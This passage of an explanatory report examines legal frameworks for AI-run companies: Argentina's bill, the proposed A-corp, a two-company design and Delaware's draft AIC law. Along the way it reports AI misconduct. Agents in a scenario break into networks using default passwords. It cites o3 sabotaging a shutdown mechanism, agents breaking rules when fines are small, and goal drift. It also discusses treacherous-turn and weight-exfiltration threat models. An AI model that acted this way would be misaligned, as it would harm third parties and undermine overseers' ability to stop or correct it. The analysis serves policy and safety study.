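The danger to the public is real, but the company may contribute less to it than LoPucki suggests. American banks generally have to identify a human who controls a company before opening an account for it, so Helen's company might struggle to open an account after she left. A criminal program could use cryptocurrency instead, but it doesn't need a company for that. It would need a company mainly for things that require a legal name, such as leasing a warehouse, and human criminals already use shell companies to do this.

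LoPucki's argument about competition between governments is harder to answer. States earn fees from the companies they register, and a company can move its legal home if it dislikes the rules. A state that bans algorithmic entities may therefore lose business to one that doesn't, without reducing the number of such entities. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, so a ban would also be hard to enforce.

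Bayern largely agrees with LoPucki about the facts. Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts decide questions about how a company is run under the law of the place where it was formed, so one permissive state could be enough to make such companies possible. In Cambridge Blog's *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), he says that regulators would find it very hard to prevent them even if they wanted to, because there are so many jurisdictions and so many ways to build them. LoPucki considers algorithmic entities a threat to humanity for this reason. Bayern thinks they could be useful, though in 2014 he considered it too early for firm opinions about whether the law should welcome them.

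The doctrine covers matters such as who can bind the company, but not whether the company must pay for the harm it does. If Helen's company is formed in one state and deletes the records of a clinic in another, the second state can still apply its own negligence law. That state could also require any business storing medical records to have a human manager or carry insurance.

### What Argentina's bill allows

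Argentina's government sent its bill to Congress on 29 May 2026. Muñoz (2026) reports in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* that the bill would replace a companies law from 1972. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, is the bill's main sponsor. El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina*, written before the bill was ready, explains that the existing law does not provide for a company without people. The shareholders may be other companies, but humans must represent them.

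Press reports disagree about whether the bill would change this. Much of the confusion arises because the bill covers two different arrangements, the DAO (the kind of blockchain body that would govern ETHOS) and the "automated company".

Articles 258 to 265 would make the DAO a type of company that runs on a blockchain program, its protocol, with rules that keep several humans in view:

- **Founding:** A promoter signs the founding document, which must identify them, and enters the company in the public registry.
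- **Ownership:** Members hold digital tokens instead of ordinary shares. The protocol must prevent anyone from buying or transferring tokens until the company has checked their identity.
- **Management:** Article 260 requires human administrators. The registry must record their appointment and departure.
- **Records:** The company may keep its books digitally if the public can verify them and someone could later reconstruct what it owned at any moment.
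- **Closure:** Grounds for dissolving the company include a permanent failure of the protocol, or a change to it that defeats the identity checks.

The bill would require a DAO to have identified members and a human administrator, so Helen could not form one and leave it to run without humans.

The bill may still leave victims without full compensation. Suppose a DAO matches lorry drivers with customers, and its protocol wrongly marks a driver, Lucía, as a fraudster. She loses work worth 40 million pesos. Under the bill, the company is liable, up to the value of its assets, for harm that its protocol causes, so she can claim against it without finding the programmer. If the company has only 10 million pesos, she might try to claim the rest from its administrator. But the administrator is liable for intentional harm, for abusing their powers, and for breaking the law, the company's rules or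 its instructions. An administrator who did none of these things but failed to notice a flaw in the protocol might owe her nothing.

Lucía may not be able to recover her losses from the promoter either. Promoters share liability for what they do while setting up the company, but once it is properly registered, third parties can no longer hold them to those obligations. Her chance of recovering the full amount would then depend on how much capital or insurance the company had.

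She would have some help finding out what happened. The authorities could demand information about how the technology works, but would need a court order for parts of the protocol that are trade secrets. If the company had to register with Argentina's financial intelligence unit, which deals with money laundering, one of its representatives would have to serve as compliance officer.

**Automated companies.** The reports of companies without humans fit the bill's provisions on automated companies better than those on DAOs. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) says that the original text let companies use AI or algorithms to carry out operations or make administrative decisions, and did not specify that a human had to be responsible. It also says that DAOs could originally have run without humans, which is hard to reconcile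 with Article 260. Its account of automated companies is more credible because the government later announced that it would add a responsible person to them.

Software would take over the managers' work in this arrangement, but iProfesional does not suggest that the company would be ownerless like Bayern's. Shareholders could choose the software, collect the profits and presumably replace it. Limited liability would presumably protect them if the software harmed someone.

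### Who would count as responsible?

On 19 August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, told a Senate committee that automated companies would need someone to answer for them, though the final wording was still under discussion. She spoke of "physical" people being responsible, but also said that the management body should include at least one *persona jurídica* (a legal person, such as a company) with the skill to control automated systems. iProfesional reports that either a human or a legal person would be enough.

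If a company can be the responsible party, an automated freight firm could appoint a second company with almost no money. Lucía would still not be paid, even if she sued both companies. She might also find no human who could explain the decision, unless the law required one to answer for the second company.

A separate bill in the lower house, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, would avoid this by requiring every company to have at least one responsible, identifiable human domiciled in Argentina. Lucía would know whom to contact, and an Argentine court could summon that person.

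Even a named human may have little to do with the company. In the 1990s, residents of Sark, a small island in the English Channel, took fees to serve as directors of companies they did not try to run, and some held hundreds of directorships. An Argentine lawyer could similarly lend their name to 300 automated companies. Bullrich's demand for someone with enough skill to control the systems therefore matters only if the law also gives that person the power to stop the software and makes them liable if they don't use that power. Otherwise they may take the blame for the system's mistakes, as Mei could in the Singapore example.

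### The argument over the bill

*Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (Ybarra, 2026) reports that Sturzenegger told the Senate in June that there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe than others. He has a point, since human managers also make mistakes, and some steal. A program that follows fixed rules for paying suppliers may be safer than a manager who can divert payments to a relative. But an LLM agent is harder to predict than such a program, as Ash showed. The comparison also leaves out that a court can punish a dishonest manager afterwards but can't punish software.

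The government's supporters also make an economic case. Bullrich expects automated companies to create new kinds of business. An opinion piece, Diario Panorama's *La sociedad automatizada es lo que Argentina necesita* (2026), argues that the bill could attract investment in the digital economy to Argentina. This may be true, but LoPucki worries about this kind of competition. A country that wants to attract automated companies has a reason to impose few requirements on them, while many of the people they harm may live elsewhere.

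The historian Yuval Noah Harari also commented on the plan, according to La Nación's *Las incógnitas y oportunidades alrededor de las sociedades administradas por IA* (2026). Harari has warned in recent years that AI systems could gain power through the legal rights of companies. Existing companies are legal persons, but humans make their decisions. If an AI made those decisions, it could earn money, hire lawyers and pay lobbyists to change the law in its favour.

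This problem is much broader than whether Lucía gets her 40 million pesos, and compulsory insurance would not address it. It is most serious for a memberless company like Helen's, which has no shareholders to withdraw the money or dismiss the software. Shareholders who keep those powers are a partial safeguard, though they may not use them while profits are good. A legislature could also restrict lobbying and political donations by automated companies without banning the companies.

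Experts told the Spanish news agency EFE that the bill was a leap into the void and would turn Argentina into a "laboratory of artificial impunity" (ABC Color, *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"*, 2026). The report describes the bill as granting legal personality to AI, which is wrong for DAOs, where the company is the legal person and humans administer it. The charge of impunity is much stronger against the original provisions on automated companies. If no human has to answer for the software's decisions, prosecutors may find nobody to punish, and victims' compensation depends on what the company owns. Bullrich's amendment would meet part of this criticism if it required a human with real control.

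EFE also reports that the bill has no precedent worldwide. If Bayern is right, Americans could already form companies with even fewer humans in them, but they would be relying on a gap in statutes written for other purposes. A national legislature would be taking a new step by approving such companies deliberately. Unlike a gap in the law, deliberate approval would at least let Argentina set conditions.

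The government has had to bargain for votes on the bill. Muñoz lists liability, state control, money laundering and jobs among the objections that senators heard in June. The committee debate resumed in August after a delay, according to Ybarra (2026) in *Senado*. Bullrich announced her amendment a week later, when the Senate did not expect to vote before the second week of September. Beraza (2026) reports in *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* that the government was still negotiating changes to win votes at the end of August. EFE's report of 27 September still described it as a bill.

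## The algorithmic corporation: a company owned by humans and run by AI agents

Argentina's bill would make an automated company answer with its assets for harm its AI agents cause, but a victim would first have to find out which company's agents were involved. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein raise this objection in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). To make such a company visible, they say, the bill only requires it to declare its automation in its charter and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. They propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which is run by AI agents and identifies itself in every transaction. Unlike Helen's memberless company, an A-corp always has a human owner.

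### Which AI did it?

Arbel and colleagues open *How to Count AIs* with a story set in 2030. One Saturday the Claude app on a homeowner's phone offers to speed up her internet connection, and she taps "Yes". Claude starts seventeen copies of itself. Some consult a service that runs on GPT-7, while cheap Qwen agents examine nearby routers and Amazon's Alexa coordinates with the group. Twenty minutes later Alexa reports that it can improve the connection by 60%. It offers her the technical details, and she declines.

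Three months later, two FBI agents knock on her door. Her home network has been using other people's networks, including a defence contractor's, because some AI agent entered default passwords. The FBI considers this a felony under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law Amazon used against Perplexity. She asks Claude to investigate, and it finds that the Qwen agents consulted a mapping service called MeshBoost and that something calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the routes. The Qwen agents no longer exist, MeshBoost says it only passes on its users' data, and nobody claims the agent that approved the route.

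An investigator would want to know which human was behind the agent that approved the route. Perhaps someone set a GPT-7 agent to recruit home networks for a crime, and a Claude agent was tricked into helping. Or perhaps one of the agents assumed, without checking, that the networks were open to the public. Thin identity, which links an agent's action to a responsible human or organisation, would show the investigator whom to question. Banks create a similar link when they check who their customers are. Arbel and colleagues expect people to resist thin identity, because those who run agents are less exposed to liability if nobody can trace what the agents do.

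It is harder to say how many AI agents took part. The original Claude and its copies could count as one agent or eighteen, because they start out identical but may receive different instructions. Agents from several companies can also work as a team, and one agent can gradually change its model, memory and instructions until nothing of the original remains. Thick identity means identifying each AI agent as a distinct, lasting unit with stable goals.

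The law needs thick identity if it is to penalise agents themselves. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, with Anna getting the blame for whatever either of them does. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not change Betty's behaviour. But if each twin is happy as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's wrongs and transfer her own property to Betty before a court can seize it, so the law has to treat the twins as one agent. How to count AI agents therefore depends on which of them share goals, and nobody can observe that directly.

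The answer may also differ between models. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told in the prompt that the computer held their only copy, so the survival of a copy seems to make some difference, at least for those models.

### A company with a digital key

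An A-corp is a legal person that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its founders must disclose who owns it, and a change of ownership takes effect only once it is recorded. Each A-corp has a unique number, which is harder to confuse than a trade name.

The government also issues each A-corp a digital key, a secret code that produces signatures other people can check but cannot forge. A national registry stores a matching public code, so a shop or bank can check a signature in a fraction of a second. Web browsers use much the same method to confirm that they have reached the right website. An action legally counts as the company's only if it carries the company's digital certificate.

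Suppose Nadia owns A-corp #47291, which runs her personal assistant, and has put $2,000 into its account. A purchase might go like this:

1. Nadia gives the key to an AI manager and asks it to improve her internet connection.
2. The manager starts several copies of itself and gives each a token, a signed permission for certain actions only. One copy may inspect the network settings without changing them, and another may spend up to $100.
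3. The copy with the spending limit orders an $80 signal booster from a shop and presents its token.
4. The shop checks that the company exists and that the token is genuine and covers the order.
5. The company now has a contract with the shop. The copy that placed the order can disappear a minute later without affecting it.
6. If the company does not pay, the shop sues it, and the registry leads to Nadia.

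If the copy had tried to buy a $140 router, the check would have failed and the shop would have known not to send it. This is better than the $900 laptop refund, where the customer had to guess what the shop's agent was allowed to promise. If the copy presents a valid token but buys the wrong booster, the company also cannot argue that the copy disobeyed orders, because in law there is nobody inside the company except the company itself.

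The design suits contracts much better than injuries to strangers, because an agent can harm a stranger without being asked for a signature. The agent in the story did not need a token to type a default password into the contractor's router, and MJ Rathbun did not need one to publish its attack on Shambaugh. An agent that is about to do something illegal can leave the signature out. The rule that an unsigned act is not the company's act, if read literally, would then protect the company. Signed records might still help an investigator if, for instance, an agent had used its token to buy the routing service.

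### What the owner has to pay

Arbel and colleagues would give owners limited liability. If Nadia's company causes $50,000 of damage, she would normally lose only the $2,000 she put in. She could owe more if:

- she told the agents to do the harmful thing;
- she was negligent in creating the AI system that did it;
- she authorised the company to negotiate on her behalf, and it made a contract that binds her;
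- she gave the company too little money, mixed its money with her own or used it to hide a fraud, so that a court pierces the veil.

They want courts to be strict about the last of these because A-corps would be so easy to create. They would also consider unlimited liability if experience showed it was necessary.

They want to start with limited liability because making an owner pay for harm she could not have prevented does not deter anything, and because the protection encourages people to register. The registration argument is much weaker if registration becomes compulsory, which they eventually want. The deterrence argument leaves out compensation. A neighbour who loses $50,000 needs the money whether or not Nadia could have prevented the loss, and it was Nadia who chose to use the agents.

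The rule on inadequate capital could help the neighbour a great deal, but nobody knows how much capital a personal assistant needs. A statutory minimum or compulsory insurance would be more predictable than leaving a judge to decide after the accident how much was enough.

### How a penalty might deter software

The registry and the disclosure of owners deal with thin identity. Arbel and colleagues also make a more ambitious claim, that A-corps would let the law deter AI agents directly. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

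1. The humans who build and use agents cannot foresee or control everything the agents do, so holding only humans liable deters too little.
2. Capable agents pursue goals and need resources to reach them, so they will avoid actions that are likely to cost them those resources.
3. A penalty deters only if it falls on the agent, or the group of agents with shared goals, that did the harm.
4. If agents hold resources through a company, the agent with the key has a reason to share control only with agents that share its goals.
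5. Companies whose managers get this wrong lose their money and close.
6. So the surviving A-corps will be units with fairly stable goals, and the law can deter them by taking their property.

To support the first premise, they compare an agent with a Walmart employee who murders people. Walmart's managers usually could not have known, while the employee could have chosen not to kill, so the law punishes the employee and does not rely on suing Walmart. The people behind an AI agent can be in Walmart's position because the agent's goals come from a mixture of training, standing instructions, the user's request and its situation. Training may also teach the wrong lesson, just as a puppy scolded for urinating in the living room may conclude that the bedroom is allowed.

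The second premise rests on the "resource constraint thesis". An agent that runs a vending machine needs stock and an agent that looks for new drugs may need a laboratory, but both need computing power to run at all. If a court takes an agent's money, the agent's goal becomes harder to reach. For the penalty to deter it, the agent only has to include the likely loss in its plans. It doesn't have to be conscious or afraid of the penalty.

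**Incentives.** The fourth premise explains why an A-corp would organise itself sensibly. Suppose one copy of Claude is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another is told to book one to Copenhagen. The Istanbul copy holds the company's key. If it gives the Copenhagen copy full control, that copy may spend the money on a ticket to Copenhagen, and no court will help, because the purchase carried a valid signature. The Istanbul copy therefore starts by letting the other compare taxi prices, and might later let it book a taxi. The Copenhagen copy accepts because it cannot buy anything without a company. The result would resemble an ordinary business, with a few trusted managers and many workers who have narrow powers.

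Some managers will trust the wrong agent. If two agents with conflicting goals both gain full control, each has a reason to spend the company's money before the other does, and the company soon fails. Over time, the surviving companies would be those whose most powerful agents work towards the same goals. This would happen without a regulator having to count the agents or discover their goals.

This is a clever way around the counting problem, because it replaces a question about what happens inside the software with a question about who controls a bank account. But it depends heavily on how agents behave.

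### Do agents respond to penalties?

People have more control over software than the Walmart comparison suggests. Nadia can restrict her agents in the ways Singapore's IMDA advises, and she can choose not to use them for dangerous work. Strict liability would give her a reason to do both, even though she cannot predict each of the agents' actions.

Another difference is that the Walmart employee bears his own punishment by going to prison, while an A-corp's fine comes out of money that ultimately belongs to its owner. After losing $2,000, Nadia might replace the software with a safer model. Her agents would then behave better because the law had deterred her.

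*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) disputes the second premise, arguing that AI systems have no bodies or feelings through which punishment could influence them, so the law should keep connecting their actions to legal persons, and through those to humans. Arbel and colleagues would reply that a penalty only has to obstruct an AI system's goals. Experiments testing whether that is enough have so far had mixed results.

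*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required large purchases to come from certified suppliers, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the prompt stated the rule as a requirement and did not mention a fine, Gemini 3 Flash always chose a certified supplier. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it chose one only 34% of the time. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, the rate returned to 100%. Two other models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash, always obeyed the rule even when an audit was unlikely and the fine was small.

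Gemini's choices partly support the premise, because it obeyed when the expected fine was high and often disobeyed when it was low. But it complied less often with a small fine than with none, perhaps because it treated the fine as a price for disobeying. Legislators who created A-corps and then enforced the rules weakly might therefore make some agents less law-abiding. Other pressures can also outweigh a penalty. When the prompt merely mentioned the regulation, the fine was small, and the user had an urgent deadline, every model complied in 9% of trials or fewer. The employer would have paid the fines in this study, so the results do not show how an agent would protect its own resources.

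*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) used a game in which each of four players decides how many of 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. When human players could punish one another, their contributions in the final round rose by about twelve tokens. LLM agents' contributions fell slightly when they had the same option.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) found that sanctions in a simulated town of Grok agents did not change the conduct of the agents that received them. This is weaker evidence against the A-corp than it seems, because 54 of the 57 sanctions in one of its studies fell on a single agent instructed to cause conflict, and a penalty that creates more conflict does not obstruct that goal. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also designed the study's rival system, which blocks harmful actions in advance.

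None of these agents risked losing the computing power it ran on, the sanction most important to the resource constraint thesis. More capable agents may also plan further ahead and give penalties more weight. For now, the second premise is a reasonable prediction about some agents, but a legislature would take a risk by relying on it for all of them.

### Unstable goals and careless managers

*The Static Agent Assumption*, a direct reply to the proposal, accepts that the law needs to identify AI agents but doubts that they are stable enough for penalties to deter them. It argues that an agent can move between levels of intentionality within a single task. It might, for example, weigh the legal risks while making a plan and then carry out hundreds of steps without considering them again. A penalty designed for an agent that weighs risks would have little effect on those steps.

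*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) offers some evidence on whether agents keep to an assigned goal. Its agents had to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund, and recent models mostly kept to this goal even under pressure to abandon it. But when given a record of weaker agents drifting from the goal, they often drifted too and did not correct themselves. This could be a problem for an A-corp in which a capable manager agent reads the work of many cheaper, weaker agents.

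Arbel and colleagues would expect market selection to eliminate companies whose agents lose track of their goals. *The Static Agent Assumption* objects that selection works only after the harm, so it penalises harm without preventing it. If Nadia's company went bankrupt after breaking into the defence contractor's network, the bankruptcy would not undo the break-in.

Selection also favours whatever keeps a company solvent. If courts catch one fraud in ten, a dishonest company may outlast its honest competitors. Its agents could share a stable goal and pursue it by cheating customers. Whether the company obeys the law would still depend on how often victims and prosecutors catch it breaking the law.

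The fourth premise assumes that an AI manager will be careful with its key. A manager that gave in to strangers as readily as Ash and Jarvis did in the laboratory might give a fraudster full control of the company, and the company would have to answer for everything the fraudster signed. Nadia would be wise to keep the master key herself and give the manager a limited token, which would make the company safer, but also less autonomous than the one Arbel and colleagues have in mind.

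The manager's incentive to protect the company's money also depends on Nadia, who owns the profits and can take them out and close the company. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that owners might let their agents use some of the assets for their own goals, as a kind of salary. Owners would probably agree only if it made the agents noticeably more productive. Without such a salary, an agent whose goals differ from its owner's has less to lose from a fine than the argument requires.

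### Agents that stay outside

An agent could also avoid the system by finding money or computing power elsewhere. It might copy its model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, to a server its developer does not control. Arbel and colleagues reply that weights in a folder are like DNA in a test tube, because they do nothing until someone supplies computing power. A company selling computing power would prefer a customer it can sue. That should be true of reputable sellers, but an agent could use a stolen credit card or break into someone else's server.

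They accept that voluntary registration will not be enough, for four reasons:

- A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had a chance to check its credentials.
- Some agents will show false credentials, and some people will believe them.
- Some customers, such as money launderers, want the agent to be anonymous.
- Others would rather not ask, because checks cost money and may drive away business.

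The law should therefore eventually require AI agents to act through A-corps when they deal with the public, and require businesses and platforms to check their credentials. A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm. As with the identifier of Rosa's agent, the check need not reveal the owner's name to the business.

A full mandate might have required GitHub to turn MJ Rathbun away, or at least have let Shambaugh trace the agent to a company. Arbel and colleagues describe a lighter version that covers only areas such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure. That version probably would not have covered MJ Rathbun, since submitting code and writing a blog are not usually dangerous.

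LoPucki's warning about competition between governments applies here too, because a country could attract A-corps by requiring little information about their owners. Arbel and colleagues answer that a large country can control access to its customers and its computing power, wherever a company is registered. They hope countries will eventually recognise one another's A-corps if these meet minimum standards, but they expect slow negotiations.

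Arbel and colleagues think legislators could start from existing law. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise DAOs, the blockchain organisations that also appear in Argentina's bill, so both states have accepted that software can take over some of the work of managers. But Arbel and colleagues would not use a blockchain for A-corps, because many blockchain systems protect anonymity and avoid government control.

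*The Static Agent Assumption* supports the registry but would enact it separately, and warns that a compulsory A-corp system would be hard for a legislature to undo. Enacting the registry first seems better, because it can connect an agent to a human or an ordinary company, as the identifier schemes do, and remains useful even if penalties turn out to have little effect on software.

### Hidden aims and growing wealth

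Some AI safety researchers worry about a "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well while it is weak and pursues harmful goals once it is powerful. An A-corp might help such an agent by letting it build up money legally. Arbel and colleagues reply that an agent with bad goals would seek resources anyway, and that courts can see and seize what an A-corp owns. They add that a lawful way to gain resources makes breaking the law less attractive, and that other A-corps that profit from trade would have a reason to help stop one that turned against everyone else. Arbel and colleagues do not claim that this solves the whole problem.

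Visible assets would help if the authorities noticed the danger in time. But the threat of seizure deters an agent only while it expects the state to be able to carry it out, and a powerful enough agent may no longer expect that. Having many other A-corps may also offer less protection than expected, because if most of them run on the same model, they could share the same hidden goal.

Another objection is that successful A-corps could come to control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that AI will produce great wealth in any case, and that without A-corps that wealth may go to a few technology companies. Governments could tax A-corps, support people who lose their jobs, and let a company grow only if it has a good safety record.

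On paper, an A-corp's wealth belongs to its human owners, so a more immediate problem may be that a few people own most of the companies. The proposed remedies also depend on voters and legislators keeping enough power to impose them. The three scholars respond to Harari's warning about AI-run companies in CLS Blue Sky Blog, arguing that owner disclosure and credentials the state can revoke would make legal personhood a way to control these companies. That is convincing for a company like Nadia's, but a government would find it much harder to revoke the credentials of a company that runs the country's hospitals.

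### A holding company with a veto

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes a two-company structure that keeps a human closer to the decisions. An AI system runs the operating company from day to day, and that company can make contracts and own property. A holding company, controlled by a human, owns the operating company and serves as its director, with the power to veto its decisions or shut it down. Brensing suggests Cyprus or Malta because their laws let one company be the director of another.

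The operating company's founding documents would bar it from working on weapons or violating human rights, and would require it to publish quarterly reports and undergo an independent audit every year. Certain events, which Brensing calls exit triggers, would end its autonomy. A crime or a serious security breach would suspend it immediately, while several well-founded complaints would lead to an investigation. The holding company would then take direct control, and might close the business and distribute its assets.

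Suppose the AI runs a translation business and mistranslates the dose of a medicine, which costs a hospital €200,000, but the operating company has only €30,000. One objection is that the structure has only moved responsibility to a company that cannot pay. Brensing replies that the hospital at least knows whom to sue, without investigating a chain of developers and suppliers, and that courts can pierce the corporate veil if someone uses the structure to escape legal obligations.

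But an honest translation business would not meet that test. Brensing describes the holding company as ultimately liable, but a parent company does not normally owe its subsidiary's debts, and this parent might have little money. The hospital would need either a written guarantee of those debts from the holding company or an insurance policy large enough to cover them.

Brensing's design relies much less than the A-corp on the AI system's response to penalties. If losing money does not deter the agent, a human can still switch it off. The design also uses existing company law, so nobody has to wait for a national registry. Its weakness is the human supervisor, who may approve decisions as quickly as Mei approved drafts in the Singapore example. The exit triggers would limit further damage, but most apply only after something has gone wrong. A business could combine the two designs by giving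 the operating company a digital key and letting the holding company revoke it.

Brensing's purposes also differ from those of Arbel and colleagues, who set aside whether AI systems are conscious. Brensing thinks uncertainty about consciousness is a reason to build institutions for cooperation between humans and AI. The operating company would have to spend half its net profits on research, legal work and political advocacy, including for the possible recognition of artificial entities. This comes close to what worries Harari, but a legislature could adopt the two-company structure without the spending requirement. Brensing's pilot, using Cypriot companies, was still in development when the paper appeared.

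## Delaware's draft law for artificial intelligence companies

Delaware is considering a new type of company, the artificial intelligence company (AIC). It falls between Brensing's two companies, which would rely on existing law, and the A-corp, which would need a national registry. An AI agent would manage the AIC, and a single owner would fund it. At first, the state would allow AICs only as a supervised experiment.

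Delaware's decision matters outside the state because nearly 2.3 million businesses, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, have their legal home there (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). Quinn also describes a San Francisco shop where an AI agent called Luna decides on stock and prices and hires the staff. Legally, Luna is presumably software that the shop's owner uses. The Delaware proposal would let a similar agent be a company's legally recognised manager.

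Delaware News reported that state legislators passed a resolution in 2025 calling for draft legislation by January 2026. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) gave the work to a subcommittee, and the Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, formed a separate group to look for a suitable structure. The resulting draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June 2026. According to Quinn, nobody had introduced it as of 19 November. The local news site Spotlight Delaware expects legislators to take it up in 2027. Because the draft includes a tax, three-fifths of the members of each house would have to vote for it.

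### A supervised experiment

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a government lets selected firms try something new under supervision, with some rules relaxed. Delaware's would last 30 months.

Suppose Owen owns Northlight LLC, a Delaware company. He wants an AI agent to run a cold store where other businesses keep frozen food. The agent would set the temperature, agree prices with customers and pay suppliers. Under the draft, Northlight would go through these steps:

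1. Northlight applies. It describes the business, the risks, how it will test the agent and how it will wind the test down. It lists every state rule from which it wants an exemption, and swears that it is able to switch the agent off.
2. The Secretary of State, who runs the sandbox as its Administrator, reviews the application within ten business days and makes a recommendation.
3. A committee approves or rejects the application, normally within 30 days of receiving it.
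4. Northlight forms Northlight Storage AIC and receives a registration number. It then has up to 24 months to complete the test.

The committee would have ten voting members: the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice, the chair of the AI Commission, two lawyers and two AI specialists chosen by the governor, and two people chosen by the Secretary of State. The Chief Justice is an odd choice because Delaware's Court of Chancery would hear disputes about these companies, and its decisions are appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court, where the Chief Justice sits.

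For example, Northlight might ask to operate without a warehouse licence. The agency that issues the licence could refuse, and the committee would have to accept the refusal. No exemption would protect Northlight from criminal law, consumer protection law or a claim for damages. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, told Spotlight Delaware he could not predict which exemptions companies would want.

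Before dealing with a customer, the AIC would have to disclose who owns it, when the test will end, where to complain, that its owner has a liability shield, and that Delaware does not endorse it. A customer who goes ahead would accept that only the Court of Chancery, which sits without a jury, can hear a dispute about the transaction.

The AIC may test its business only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity. Read literally, this rule would keep a shop like Luna's out of the sandbox, because its customers are individuals, not entities. The rule would protect consumers from bad deals, but it would not protect people who have no dealings with the company. If the cold store leaked ammonia, the family next door would have received no disclosure, though they would at least be free to sue in another court.

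Northlight would have to report problems to the Administrator, produce its records on request, and keep them for at least two years after the test. The draft exempts the records Northlight submits from the state's freedom of information law, so the public could not inspect them. A customer who sued could presumably still demand documents from Northlight, but a journalist could not find out how many complaints the state had received.

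If the Administrator has reasonable grounds to think that Northlight is breaking the law, harming residents or going beyond its approved plan, the Administrator can suspend the test immediately and order the AIC to dissolve. Northlight could appeal only to the committee, which the Secretary of State chairs. An agent that can do damage within minutes may justify such strong powers. But stopping the agent would still depend on whether Northlight can switch it off, as it swore it could.

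Admission looks like the weaker part of the scheme. The committee has to decide whether the applicant understands its agent and has an adequate plan for testing it, but the draft does not require an independent test of the agent first. The Administrator would also have little time to commission one within ten business days.

### One owner and an AI manager

An AIC has exactly one owner, called its member. The chapter on AICs would let an individual be the member, but only entities can apply to the sandbox, so during the experiment every member would be a company or similar body. Owen would therefore have two layers of limited liability between himself and the cold store.

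An AIC that loses its member must dissolve. This rules out the memberless company that Bayern described, at least in this form. If the AIC loses its agent, Northlight must run the business itself and appoint another agent within 30 days.

Under the draft, the manager "is an agent of the AIC". For these companies, that would settle the argument over whether software can legally be an agent. If the manager agrees to store 40 tonnes of fish at a foolishly low price, the company could not escape the contract by arguing that a program cannot represent anyone.

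The manager must document every action in a signed record. Unlike the A-corp proposal, the draft does not make the company's responsibility depend on a signature. The draft does not define an action, so it is unclear how much the records would contain. For example, an agent that adjusts a thermostat 500 times a day might sign 500 records or one.

An AIC could carry on any lawful business except banking. Spotlight Delaware asked the principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant. He said "fair enough", but did not believe a company would try it. The committee could also reject such an application, but it would lose that power if the state later made AICs generally available without a sandbox.

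Zeberkiewicz also said that agents might file and defend lawsuits, but the June text lets only the member start a lawsuit in the company's name. If a customer doesn't pay, the agent can send reminders, but Northlight has to decide whether to sue. This limit seems sensible, given how easily an agent could produce a thousand lawsuits. A victim who sues the AIC can deliver the papers to its registered agent (here a human or firm that accepts legal documents). The registered agent must have a staffed office in Delaware and contact details for a human representative of the member. The European experts who opposed the electronic person had asked who would represent it, and under Delaware's draft the owner would represent the AIC.

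### What the agent knew and intended

*AI Accountability from the Outside In* raises the same concern as Ayres and Balkin, that AI may cause harm when no human or company had the state of mind the law requires.

For example, a fish wholesaler asks whether the cold store has had any temperature failures in the past year. The agent says no, although its own logs record one in March. Nobody at Northlight sees the question. To prove fraud, the wholesaler would normally need to show that someone knew the answer was false.

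Section 81-103 of the draft deals with this through two presumptions:

- **Knowledge:** the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training.
- **Intent:** the agent intended whatever it did, and also intended the consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen.

The agent's logs record the failure in March, so the court would presume that the company knew about it. The court would also presume that the agent meant to give the answer and meant the wholesaler to rely on it, since anyone could foresee that. These presumptions have much the same effect as the objective standards that Ayres and Balkin recommend.

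The knowledge presumption may go too far. A language model trained on much of the public internet can derive an enormous number of facts when asked the right question. For example, it could perhaps work out that a particular coolant corrodes a particular valve. The company would then be presumed to know this even if the agent had never considered it. The law doesn't usually treat human managers as knowing everything they could have worked out.

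It is also unclear whether the company could rebut the presumption, so a court would have to decide. The word "presumed" suggests that the company could, by bringing evidence that the agent did not know. But the same section provides that a person who "is deemed to know" a fact under this rule knows it, which suggests that the company could not.

Neither presumption covers the member. The wholesaler might easily prove that the AIC committed fraud and still be unable to collect anything from Northlight.

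### When the owner has to pay

Section 81-303 sets out the member's protection in four clauses.

Under clause (a), only the AIC is liable for its debts, as with an ordinary LLC. A customer could still sue Northlight for its own conduct, such as choosing an agent it knew to be unreliable.

Under clause (b), a failure to observe formalities is not enough by itself to make the member pay. These formalities probably include keeping the signed records. If the agent stopped keeping them, the Administrator could shut the company down, but Northlight would not lose its protection for that reason alone.

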